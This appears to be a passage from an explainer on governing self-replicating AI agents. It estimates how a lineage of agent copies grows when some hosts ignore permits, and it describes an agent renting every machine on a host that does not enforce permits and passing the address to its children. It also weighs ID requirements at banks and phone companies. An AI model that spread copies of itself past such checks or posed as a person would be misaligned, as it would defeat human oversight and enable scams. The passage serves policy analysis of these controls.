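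A few hosts that ignore permits can be enough to keep a lineage of agents growing. Suppose each agent tries to start three children on randomly chosen hosts, and only attempts on hosts that ignore permits succeed. If a quarter of hosts ignore them, each agent has 0.75 children on average, and the lineage eventually dies out. If half do, the average is 1.5, and the lineage can grow. But agents don't have to choose at random. An agent that has found one host that ignores permits can rent all three machines there and pass the address on to its children, so the lineage could grow even if nearly every other host enforced permits.

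Other services can still limit what such a copy achieves. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most justified for large financial transactions and for contacting people. If banks and telephone companies required an ID for these, an unregistered copy would have to pose as a person or borrow an ID. It might succeed, but if it failed, it would find it harder to run scams or earn the money for its next machine.
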